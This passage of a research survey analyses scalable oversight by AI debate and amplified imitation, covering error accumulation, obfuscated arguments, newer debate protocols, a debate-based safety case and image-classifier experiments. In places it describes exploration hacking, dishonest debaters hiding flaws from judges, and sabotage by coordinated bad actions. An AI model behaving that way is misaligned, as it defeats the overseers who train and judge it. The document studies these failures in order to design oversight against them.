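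Most of the imitator's errors would probably be harmless. If the soundness of the argument depends on just 20 of the tokens, all 20 are correct in 98 percent of transcripts. But developers can't focus training on those 20 because they don't know which they are.

Christiano pointed out another difficulty for models that write one piece at a time. An inspector may do a page of calculations, conclude that the bridge is unsafe, and say so in the first sentence of the report. A model that copies the report has to predict the conclusion before it has written any of the calculations. Christiano thought that imitating an expert exactly is generally much harder than doing the expert's task.

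A short answer can still be hard to predict. Whether a judge will approve the 1,024-step bridge analysis depends on every step and on what the debaters find, so predicting that one bit could take as much computation as writing a transcript. Kosoy's argument is stronger as a claim that the predictor doesn't have to get the wording right. Developers can also easily count how often the predictor is wrong.

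### Learning from a score and learning from a demonstration

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related claim, about models that learn from a score instead of predicting one. They trained only a tiny addition to a Qwen language model with about seven billion parameters, using a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K. With 13 trainable parameters (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, while training the model to copy worked solutions raised it only to 83 percent. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95 percent and copying reached 84 percent. Copying needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance.

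Morris and colleagues offer an explanation much like Kosoy's. A worked solution doesn't show which parts are useful steps and which are incidental wording, so a model that copies it has to store both. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program scores them. The score provides very little information, but nearly all of it is relevant, because features that help solve the problem go together with high scores, while the effects of incidental ones cancel out over many attempts.

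The experiment covers only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well. Morris and colleagues also suggest that the original model may already have contained the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. If so, the 26 bytes were enough only because the model had already learned to imitate a vast amount of human text in earlier training.

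Details that a score ignores can still matter to people. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding a model only for its final answer does not ensure that its written reasoning affects the answer, or that another model can work out the answer from that reasoning. An imitator would copy an inspector's habit of showing their calculations even if nobody had thought to reward it, and it might also copy the inspector's habit of not deceiving the judge. Some of the capacity that looks wasted on such details may therefore improve safety.

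### How errors build up

The figure of 13.5 percent assumes that errors are independent, but one mistake can lead to more. An imitator trained on an inspector's reports has seen only text that the inspector wrote. Once it writes something the inspector wouldn't have, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

In the worst case, the imitator never recovers. Let ε be its chance of making a first mistake at any given step, and H the number of steps. A mistake at step t spoils that step and all those after it, so the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly

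εH + ε(H − 1) + … + ε ≈ εH²/2.

If ε is one in 10,000, a task of 100 steps has about half a spoiled step on average. A task of 1,000 steps, ten times as long, has about 48, nearly a hundred times as many. Researchers have tried to avoid this by letting the imitator act and asking the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches. This requires the expert to be available during training, but if a single bad step is easy to correct, the average number of spoiled steps grows only in proportion to H.

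*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict an expert's next action from recorded demonstrations, can do much better than the worst case suggests. The paper's version uses the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models, which penalizes a model heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did.

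Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and is one of N candidate models. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's average score falls short of the expert's by at most

8R ln(2N/δ)/n,

where R is the highest possible total score. H doesn't appear in the formula. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, a score between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4 percentage points, whether the task has ten steps or 10,000.

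The proof compares whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. Until they first disagree, the imitator and the expert have taken the same actions. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same along the imitator's path as along the expert's, so the expert's demonstrations provide direct evidence about that chance.

This result is consistent with the 13.5 percent, because that figure depends on how errors are distributed. If 0.2 percent of transcripts are half wrong and the rest are perfect, the average error rate is still 0.1 percent per token, but 99.8 percent of transcripts contain no error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar point about a formula that Yann LeCun used to criticize language models. The formula gives the probability that a text of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per token. It is accurate if errors are independent,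 but language models can use what they have already written, and there is evidence that their error rate sometimes falls partway through a text.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. In both, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the length of the task. The results for language generation were mostly similar, though less clear.

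Human experts are harder to imitate because they don't always write the same thing. If a judge gives a report one overall score, the report's length still doesn't matter. But the shortfall now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the judge scores each step separately, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of H.

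### A target that is too hard to copy

The result also assumes that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when none does. In the worst case, any training method that adds up a separate loss for each token can produce a model much further from the expert than the best candidate is. Under a standard statistical measure of distance over whole texts, the squared distance can be larger by a factor proportional to H, the text's length in tokens. For a 2,000-token report, a squared distance of 0.00001 for the best candidate could become roughly 0.02 for the trained model. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that another method avoids this growth, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

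Amplified imitation may often be in this situation, because its target is meant to stay ahead of the model. According to the commenter Wei Dai, Christiano thought it would be a big problem if the assisted human became too capable for any model of the chosen size to copy. The closest available copy might then be bad, as with the robot that learned to knock over blocks. This was one reason he moved towards training on human approval.

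Wei Dai suggested that the human could deliberately simplify their answers, as a teacher does for a child. They could make the answers harder until the model stopped learning well, then go back a little and try another way of improving. Simplifying the answers would reduce performance somewhat. Hubinger describes how answers could also become simpler without anyone intending it. A model that cares about the consequences of its replies might give simpler and less useful ones, because the human who reads them would then be easier to predict.

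Imitation errors can grow faster for movement than for text. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task when the actions are continuous, such as the force a robot applies. For discrete tokens, such as those in text, they grow at most polynomially. This fits Hubinger's expectation that imitation would be more competitive for intellectual work than for fine motor control.

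### What AQD inherits

Kosoy concedes that AQD also needs the resources to imitate people if it learns its base distribution from human debaters. Predicting verdicts takes fewer resources, but AQD still needs the model that generates the debaters' statements.

Selection can filter out some of the imitator's errors. Suppose only 13.5 percent of imitated arguments are free of error, but the judge always rates these above the others. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will then produce only error-free arguments. Amplified imitation has no such filter unless somebody adds one. However, if the judge prefers arguments with a certain error, the same quantilizer can make those arguments up to ten times as common.

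The uniform distribution and the simplicity prior do not require imitating people, but developers have less reason to trust them, because neither has a safety record like that of human argument. Good arguments are also hard to find under the uniform distribution. In the earlier example, only about one string in 10³⁹⁶ was readable, so no computer could find a readable one by sampling. Developers would need another way to find good arguments, and it would have to stay within the quantilizer's limit.

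### An attack that nobody knows

Even a perfect imitation may perform poorly. Wei Dai gave the example of designing a strong cryptosystem, a method for keeping messages secret, which involves trying to break each candidate design. In pure amplified imitation, the human has to know how to split the search for an attack into subquestions. Wei Dai thought this would limit the tree of subquestions to known kinds of attack, unless the human also knew how to use the tree to invent new ones. In debate, or in amplification with reinforcement learning, the human only has to recognize a successful attack.

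For instance, suppose the design gives each message a 64-bit fingerprint, and finding two messages with the same fingerprint breaks the design. A blind search would have to try around five billion messages. If a debater has discovered a shortcut, it can show the judge two such messages, and the judge can confirm the attack by computing their fingerprints. The judge doesn't need to understand the shortcut, whereas the members of a tree would have to work it out from subquestions.

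Christiano didn't see why the human would have to be an expert codebreaker. A tree could also generate possible attacks, rate them and keep the best, but that search would be dangerous in the same way as the search for the highest-rated bridge report. Christiano agreed that sometimes the only workable strategy is to try things and see what works. He thought people would then need a way to make the candidates safe before trying them.

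Wei Dai's limit therefore applies to imitation without search. The example is also unusually favourable to debate, because a successful attack settles the question. The judge would learn much less from a failed attack, as in the bridge analysis.

### The imitation plateau

In 2020, Kosoy described a scenario she called an imitation plateau. An AI that imitates people might come close to human ability but lack something people use to learn about the world. This could happen because a human mind is easier to model than the whole world. The AI might run faster than a person, or imitate people at their best, but it would have no easy way to become much more intelligent. Progress could then stall until researchers found what was missing.

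One reply was that amplification could end the plateau, because imitators close to human level would be good enough to use as parts of a larger system, which a new model could learn to copy. Kosoy answered that this copying step, called distillation, might fail if the larger system was too complex for the model to learn. Rohatgi and colleagues later described mathematically one way copying can fail for this reason.

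Language models have since made rich imitation practical. They learn mainly by predicting human text, and they can write fluently about almost any subject. Their success is evidence against the fear that nobody could build a useful predictor of such complex output, and it supports Hubinger's guess about intellectual tasks. But it doesn't show that a model can copy one careful inspector accurately enough to fill all 2,047 places in the bridge tree.

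Reinforcement learning on top of imitation then drove much of the progress in reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it central to systems such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, partly because a program can check the answers to many reasoning problems automatically. So if there was a plateau, developers got past it largely with rewards rather than the amplified imitation proposed in the reply to Kosoy. Hubinger had warned that reinforcement learning could take much more compute than language modelling, because a model has to generate its own attempts and learns little from each. He added that the comparison wouldn't matter if powerful systems needed reinforcement learning anyway. Starting with a good imitator also reduces the compute needed, since the model already succeeds some of the time.

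### How much the reward adds

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a small Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and looks for the parts of a text that account for the improvement. On 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the original model solved 10 percent on a single attempt and the trained one solved 19.3 percent.

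The researchers then let the original model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, they used the trained model's. The two differed at about 4 percent of positions, or around 250 tokens in an average solution. This raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, achieving about nine-tenths of the full gain. Just making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, produced about a third of the gain.

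These numbers support Kosoy's claim that only a small part of a long text matters. But an imitator can't easily focus on that part, since Zhang and colleagues needed the trained model to identify the 4 percent. Each replaced token affected what the original model wrote next, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. A model that had learned to write plausible mathematics still had to produce the other 96 percent of tokens.

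Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. One test is to give a model hundreds of attempts at a problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which standard training often improved first attempts but did not increase the number of problems solved with many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. This could happen because a model rarely gets a reward on the hardest problems. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per round, it gets a reward in only about one round out of 1,250. If it never solves the problem, it never gets a reward to learn from.

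On this view, reinforcement learning resembles a quantilizer, which makes rare good outputs common but can't produce anything outside its base distribution. The imitation plateau would then survive in a weaker form, because imitation would still determine which solutions the model can reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that a model rewarded for solving simple tasks can combine those skills into lines of reasoning it could not produce before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* also claims that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its original abilities.

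Imitation is important in both positions, since current methods usually apply rewards to a model that has already learned from human text. Developers who trained debaters this way would also have to spend resources on imitation, though they would not need a perfect copy of any particular person. They would also lack the automatic checks that made rewards so effective in mathematics, where a program can confirm the answer to an AIME problem. A debate about a new bridge has to be decided by a judge who can make mistakes.

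## What it costs an honest debater to win

Debate avoids some of the work of copying a person exactly, but the honest debater may have to do far more work than the task itself requires. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the earlier debate about prime numbers, the judge only had to test one number at the end, but Bob had to know at every split which of Alice's counts was wrong. No computer could work that out for all the numbers of up to a hundred digits, while Alice could invent her counts with almost no effort.

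In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original framework assumes an honest debater who can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. If telling a lie takes little computation and refuting it takes that much, training will reward lying, and giving the honest side enough computing power to fix this would cost developers too much to stay competitive.

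### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice claims that a bridge is safe under any traffic. The deck has 60 positions, each either loaded or empty, so there are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, or about 10¹⁸. Exactly one would overload the bridge. Bob has seen thousands of similar designs and is sure that a dangerous combination exists, but neither he nor Alice knows which one. Checking every combination would take over 36,000 years at a million per second.

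Alice splits her claim in two: the bridge is safe whenever position one is loaded, and it is safe whenever position one is empty. Bob has to dispute one of these and can only guess which. After 60 exchanges, a single combination remains, and the chance that it is the dangerous one is about one in 10¹⁸. The judge checks it, finds it safe and rules for Alice.

The judge can't solve the problem by trusting Bob. If the bridge were safe, an honest Alice might make the same argument, and a dishonest Bob could claim that the argument has a flaw he can't find. The two debates would look the same, so a judge who sided with Bob would reject every safe bridge that needs such an argument.

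An obfuscated argument is a long argument of this kind, with an error that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after further experiments with human debaters. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times, but nobody knows how to factor such numbers.

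Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. They were more worried by arguments about ordinary physics, where they found a general method a dishonest debater could use. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports their answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, at least one of ten such subclaims will be false 99.9 percent of the time, but the debater doesn't know which.

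As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, dishonest debaters could do this for every physics question they studied. Telling judges to distrust long arguments would not help, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments had already reached 20 or 30 claims with large parts still unexplained. An expert may know the answer from experience, but an argument a layperson can follow often has a completely different structure, and that experience may not help the expert find errors in it.

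Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate with limited debaters can be trusted in two cases: when the argument is small enough for a search to find any flaw, and when it would fail only if it had many flaws. This shrinks the class of questions that debate can answer from PSPACE to MA, where every yes answer has a short proof that a randomized program can check quickly.

They expect amplified imitation to have the same limitation. HCH would find the dangerous load because its members would examine all 2⁶⁰ combinations, but a trained model can't examine that many. When the human asks it about each half of the combinations, it will answer that the half is almost certainly safe. The human will then approve the bridge, and the next model will learn to copy that approval.

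### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can't hide an error in steps that nobody has written down. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which require a human judgment, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove three things about this protocol when human judgments are consistent:

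- The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, so it is only slightly more than the task itself.
- The number of human judgments is a constant that doesn't depend on T.
- The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

The result also covers plans a debater invents, as long as the debater writes an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end.

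Human judgments vary, so a second protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a serious flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Under this protocol, an honest Alice wins at least 60 percent of the time and a dishonest one at most 40 percent. The majority result of 101 independent debates would then be right about 98 percent of the time.

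This version requires that if the probability of each human judgment changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number. The honest debater's work and the number of human judgments both grow with K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below √T.

The 1,024-step bridge analysis fails this test. If the chance of wrongly rejecting each step rises from zero to 0.1 percent, the chance that all the steps pass falls from 100 to 36 percent. K is about 1,000 here, while √T is 32.

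A constant number of judgments can still be large. Under the formula in the published protocol, the judge collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question even when K = 1. Researchers rarely try to minimize the number in proofs like this one, so a practical version might need far fewer answers.

The more basic limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. Alice can't list 2⁶⁰ load combinations, so she can't use the protocol either to deceive the judge about the bridge or to prove honestly that a safe bridge is safe. An AI system may quickly reach a correct conclusion by methods that would take impossibly long to write out for a person.

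### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol that keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely each answer is.
2. Alice splits her claim into m subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
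4. Alice splits that subclaim in turn. She gains if Bob's new estimates contradict his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction.
5. This continues for d levels. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

In the example with 60 load positions, Bob can say that the bridge is unsafe and that each combination has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of being the dangerous one. Whichever combination Alice picks will almost certainly be safe, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 10⁻¹⁸ and she will earn almost nothing by correcting him. She also loses the reward she would have received at the start if Bob had agreed with her answer.

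But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a safe bridge, and an honest Alice couldn't expose him. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that satisfy a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's chance of changing is at most ρε. A claim that needs all of its m subclaims to be true has ρ = m. If two-thirds of published papers support a theory, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of only about 4, however many papers there are.

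The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected payoff from honesty is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and who limits her average payoff to

P(Alice is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an allowance that Bob can reduce by doing more work. Alice therefore does best by being right as often as possible.

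The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even true ones. For the safe bridge, ρ is 2 at each of 60 levels, so Alice's guaranteed payoff is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is too small to detect in training. The protocol stops the obfuscated argument from deceiving the judge, but it also rejects the honest argument that looks just like it.

The conditions are demanding even for stable arguments. With ρ = 4 and five levels, Alice is guaranteed to be right at least 95 percent of the time only if she has a stable argument, and the knowledge to defend it, on all but about one question in 400,000. Bob's work also includes a factor of m × 2³ᵐ, which is over 10 billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the correct answers, so the proof doesn't give developers a way to train him.

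The proof of the theorem failed in an early preprint because the preprint defined stability by conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

### Sampling by sensitivity

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she loses if he is right. For example, if 50 out of 99 papers support a claim, Bob can object because one mistake would overturn the majority. If he doesn't object, he chooses a subclaim at random and continues with that one.

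Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Any group of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and within that constraint Bob makes the sum of all the weights, ρ, as small as possible. He then chooses a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims form such a group, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

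Suppose each claim rests on 99 subclaims, ρ is 4 and there are five levels. The full argument ends in 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, questions. Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so about 3,070 debates give him a 95 percent chance of catching it. He needs to know how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Their guarantee holds for every question separately. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

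Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if debaters and judges can learn about human judgment only by requesting individual judgments or predicting them. The total number of requests and predictions must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. For the 1,024-step analysis, being right 95 percent of the time takes at least 922, which an AI debater could easily make. For the 2⁶⁰ load combinations, it takes about 10¹⁸. A better protocol would have to use information about how human judgment works internally, and they doubt that the known mathematical methods for doing this could be adapted to people.

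If an argument is robust enough for an honest debater to win efficiently, the second debater may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, a single AI system convinces a judge by answering questions about a computation whose result stays the same even if a small share ε of the human judgments are wrong. The number of judgments the judge has to check can then be roughly proportional to 1/ε. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves the related result that any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into an argument by one AI system with the same guarantees. This is probably because the judge can run the opponent's strategy themselves. A separate opponent could still save a human judge time by predicting judgments the judge would otherwise have to make.

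### A safety case for low-stakes work

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, worked out what debate would have to establish in such an argument. The system in question does AI research for the company that built it. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then sends out a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. UK AISI divides the case into four claims:

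1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. With such play, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate that low.
4. That many mistakes can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim requires exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the models aren't missing large rewards from untried strategies. A model might deliberately avoid a strategy so that training never reinforces it, which is known as exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never mention how a bridge's material ages, even though that argument would win. Training can't reward an argument he never makes, so his results would level off and he would seem to be playing as well as he could. Developers could look for missed rewards by sampling many arguments from a more trusted model and keeping the best, or by training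 one debater further while the other stays fixed. UK AISI acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

The second claim depends on avoiding obfuscated arguments. UK AISI relied on prover-estimator debate for this before the method was published, and so before its theorem was corrected. UK AISI had no evidence that the relevant arguments would be stable. The claim also depends on good human judgments. Random mistakes should average out during training, but shared biases will not, and accuracy on mathematics problems may be a poor guide to accuracy on questions without a known answer.

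The fourth claim limits the case to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before retraining corrects the system. Suppose each run involves 100 actions, 0.1 percent of all actions are bad, and sabotage takes three bad actions in the same run. If bad actions occur independently, sabotage happens in about one run out of 6,650. A system that coordinates its bad actions could sabotage one run out of 30 with the same average error rate. UK AISI assumes the worst about each error, so it relies on the data centre, the resets and repeated debates about each paper to ensure that sabotage requires many bad actions.

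None of this would be enough for a decision that can cause a catastrophe the first time it goes wrong. AQD ends in such a decision, because people would act on a single plan for a pivotal act. A low average error rate is weak evidence that this one plan is sound, and retraining afterwards would come too late.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for justifying a system after its developers have built it. In industries such as aviation, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. By that standard, a developer would ask how debate might fail before choosing it as a training method.

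### Judge time and unstable training

Checking one answer with Li and colleagues' protocol takes 3,070 debates, each ending with one human judgment. At ten minutes per judgment, that is about 510 hours of work. Developers would probably have a model predict most of these judgments, as Irving and colleagues proposed, but the model's systematic errors would then affect every debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated in 2026 that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits. This doesn't remove the work, because the calculation assumes debaters who can always find the error.

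Training can also waste many debates. If an argument is five levels deep, with 99 subclaims under each claim, and Bob picks subclaims uniformly at random, he would find a single hidden error an average of once in 9.5 billion debates. Until he does, Alice receives no penalty for lying. A stable argument reduces the wait to about 1,000 debates, which is feasible for training a model, but the training signal is still weak.

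Two players who learn at the same time may never reach an equilibrium. In a simple game, Alice picks a number x, Bob picks a number y, and Alice wins xy points from Bob. The equilibrium is for both to pick zero. But if each player repeatedly adjusts their number in the direction that would improve their score against the other's current number, the pair of numbers circles the equilibrium and moves further away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the pair is about 145 times as far from the equilibrium after 1,000 rounds as it was at the start.

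One possible remedy in prover-estimator debate is to let Bob adapt fully to each version of Alice before she changes again, but this requires much more training for Bob. Li and colleagues say that training is much more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy, because neither player has to keep adapting to the other, but they did not test this with trained models. UK AISI is unsure whether ordinary training methods would produce good play in a reasonable time, partly because it may be hard to train a model to turn its intuitive knowledge into a step-by-step argument.

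### When the honest debater is a quantilizer

A limit on optimization makes the honest debater's job harder because it restricts useful statements as much as harmful ones. Suppose Bob picks one of the 1,024 bridge steps uniformly at random under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, he finds the flawed step less than 10 percent of the time. To find it reliably, he needs a q of about 0.001 and a score that ranks the flawed step above the others, so something in the system has to check the steps. To find the one dangerous combination among 2⁶⁰, he would need a q of about 10⁻¹⁸, far below any value we could show to be safe from experience with human speech.

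A debate can be unfair even when both debaters have the same limit. Suppose one human debater in 1,000 would make a misleading argument, and only one in a million would think of the reply that exposes it. At q = 10⁻³, Alice can make the argument every time, while Bob has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of answering it. He can answer reliably only at about q = 10⁻⁶. Loosening the limit can therefore make debates less reliable before it makes them more reliable, which is a problem for AQD because the judge has to rule on every step along the way.

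A judge who knows that Bob is weak should also learn little when Bob fails to find a flaw. If the judge initially gives the analysis a 50 percent chance of being sound, and Bob would find an existing flaw 10 percent of the time, Bob's failure raises that chance only to about 53 percent. If Bob would find the flaw 99 percent of the time, the chance rises to 99 percent.

The limit doesn't reliably prevent obfuscated arguments either. Barnes and Christiano's human debaters could often construct them, so a base distribution learned from such debaters would contain many of them.

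Li and colleagues don't discuss quantilizers, but their protocol offers a way around Bob's weakness when arguments are stable. Once the debaters agree on how the subclaims combine, a short program can calculate the weights and choose a subclaim at random. Bob then needs no optimization for the judge's approval, and developers can compensate for his weakness by holding more debates instead of loosening the limit. Alice still has to find a stable argument and answer its subclaims correctly, which may itself require a small q. Somebody would also have to divide the dispute into subclaims, whereas Kosoy designed AQD for whole arguments.

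## Experiments with debate under varying optimization pressure

Repeated debate depends on three claims that experiments can test: that the verdict stays reliable when debaters optimize hard to win, that having an opponent helps, and that people end up with a stronger judge. Researchers have tested parts of all three, mostly in 2026. None of their experiments lets debates set their own limit, as Kosoy proposed, and none revises both the standard of judgment and the base distribution over several rounds, as Nesov suggested. An August 2026 experiment on images comes closest to Kosoy's protocol. Its debaters are quantilizers, and the researchers vary q.

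### Four cells out of 36

The experiment extends one that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018. A grid divides each image into 36 cells, and a judge that sees only four of them has to name what the image shows. The judge is a small neural network trained on images with four random cells visible. The debaters are search procedures, not language models. They see the whole image and can calculate exactly how the judge will react to any four cells.

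In consultancy, one agent names a class, such as "this is a 4", and picks four cells to show the judge. In debate, the first agent names a class, and then the two agents take turns picking cells. The first tries to raise the judge's confidence in that class, and the second tries to lower it. Each agent picks two cells, either both in one turn or one at a time over four alternating turns. At full strength, they play exact minimax, meaning each picks the best move assuming the other will also play as well as possible.

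The researchers used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They also "whitened" a copy of each set to remove simple differences between the classes, such as average brightness.

A network that sees the whole image classifies 99.2 percent of the original digits correctly, while the judge classifies 60.6 percent correctly from four random cells. If a helpful agent picks the cells, the judge also reaches 99.2 percent. Four well-chosen cells therefore contain enough information, and the difficulty is getting an agent whose goal is to win to show them.

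The researchers measured selection accuracy and judge accuracy. Selection accuracy is how often the first agent names the correct class. Judge accuracy is how often the class that the judge thinks most likely, given what it has seen, is correct. The researchers consider selection accuracy more important because developers would normally train a model with debates and then use its answers without holding a debate.

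### Loosening the limit

A consultant can choose four cells in 58,905 ways. For each class, the quantilized consultant ranks these sets by the judge's confidence in that class and averages the confidence over the best k, where q is k/58,905. It names the class with the highest average and shows one of that class's best k sets at random. At q = 1, the consultant is unoptimized and names the class that the judge favours on average over all sets. It names the correct class for about 93.5 percent of the digits, because many of the judge's mistakes on single sets cancel out.

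Suppose the image shows a 4. Averaged over all sets, the judge gives "4" a probability of 50 percent and "9" a probability of 20 percent. For the best tenth of sets for each digit, the averages are 95 and 70 percent, so a consultant with q = 0.1 says 4. But one unusual set makes the judge 99.9 percent sure of a 9, while the best set for 4 reaches only 99.8 percent, so a consultant that optimizes fully says 9.

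The results follow this pattern. The table gives selection accuracy in percent, with both debaters under the same limit and alternating single cells.

| Images | No optimization | Consultancy, full optimization | Debate, full optimization | Debate, best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
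| Clothing, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 75.4 |
| Photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.4 |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 44.9 |

Full optimization reduced the consultant's selection accuracy by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. Accuracy with debate changed little, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the unoptimized level. This supports the claim that verdicts can stay accurate under strong optimization when there is an opponent, at least for a judge of this kind.

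As k gets smaller, the judge becomes more confident in the consultant's claims even as the claims become less accurate, because the average confidence over the best k sets can only rise or stay the same. Developers who loosened the limit for as long as the judge's confidence kept rising would never stop. In autocalibrated quantilized debate (AQD), a debater who argues for stopping is supposed to prevent this, but nobody in the experiment argues about the limit.

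Judge accuracy, by contrast, rises and then falls in five of the six variants, with a peak most of the way to full optimization. For whitened digits, it starts at 58 percent with random cells, rises to 79.5 percent as the consultant finds more informative ones, and falls to 72 percent when the consultant optimizes fully. This pattern is much like the usable range of q that people using AQD would look for. However, the researchers could locate the peak because they knew what every image showed, while people using AQD would have to find it without knowing the right answers.

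### What the opponent adds

At full optimization, debate beats consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points in selection accuracy. Nearly all of that gap exists because optimization lowers accuracy under consultancy. Debate at its best optimization limit gains at most 2.87 points over no optimization, and less than one point in four of the six variants. An earlier version of the experiment found accuracy of about 95 percent for debate on digits and about 90 percent for consultancy. The new experiment gave similar results, but in it an agent with no skill at picking cells reached 93.5 percent.

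The researchers conclude that the opponent acts mainly as a regularizer, which keeps the first agent away from the rare sets that fool the judge. In the example, the consultant needs four particular cells to pass off a 4 as a 9, but a debater controls only two. This is useful, but the complexity analogy implies that debate can also establish answers that one agent's evidence never could. Debate reached at most 75.4 percent accuracy on whitened clothing, while a network that sees the whole image gets 97 percent.

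The opponent also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because it picks half of the cells only to weaken the first agent's claim. With each method at its best limit, the judge was more accurate in consultancy than in debate in four of the six variants. In debate, a stronger opponent generally made the first agent's answers slightly more accurate and the judge's own answers less accurate.

This difference matters for AQD because the purpose of a debate about loosening the limit is to produce a ruling. A method that improves answers while making rulings worse might be fine for training a model to answer questions, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to continue.

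### Judges who learn from being fooled

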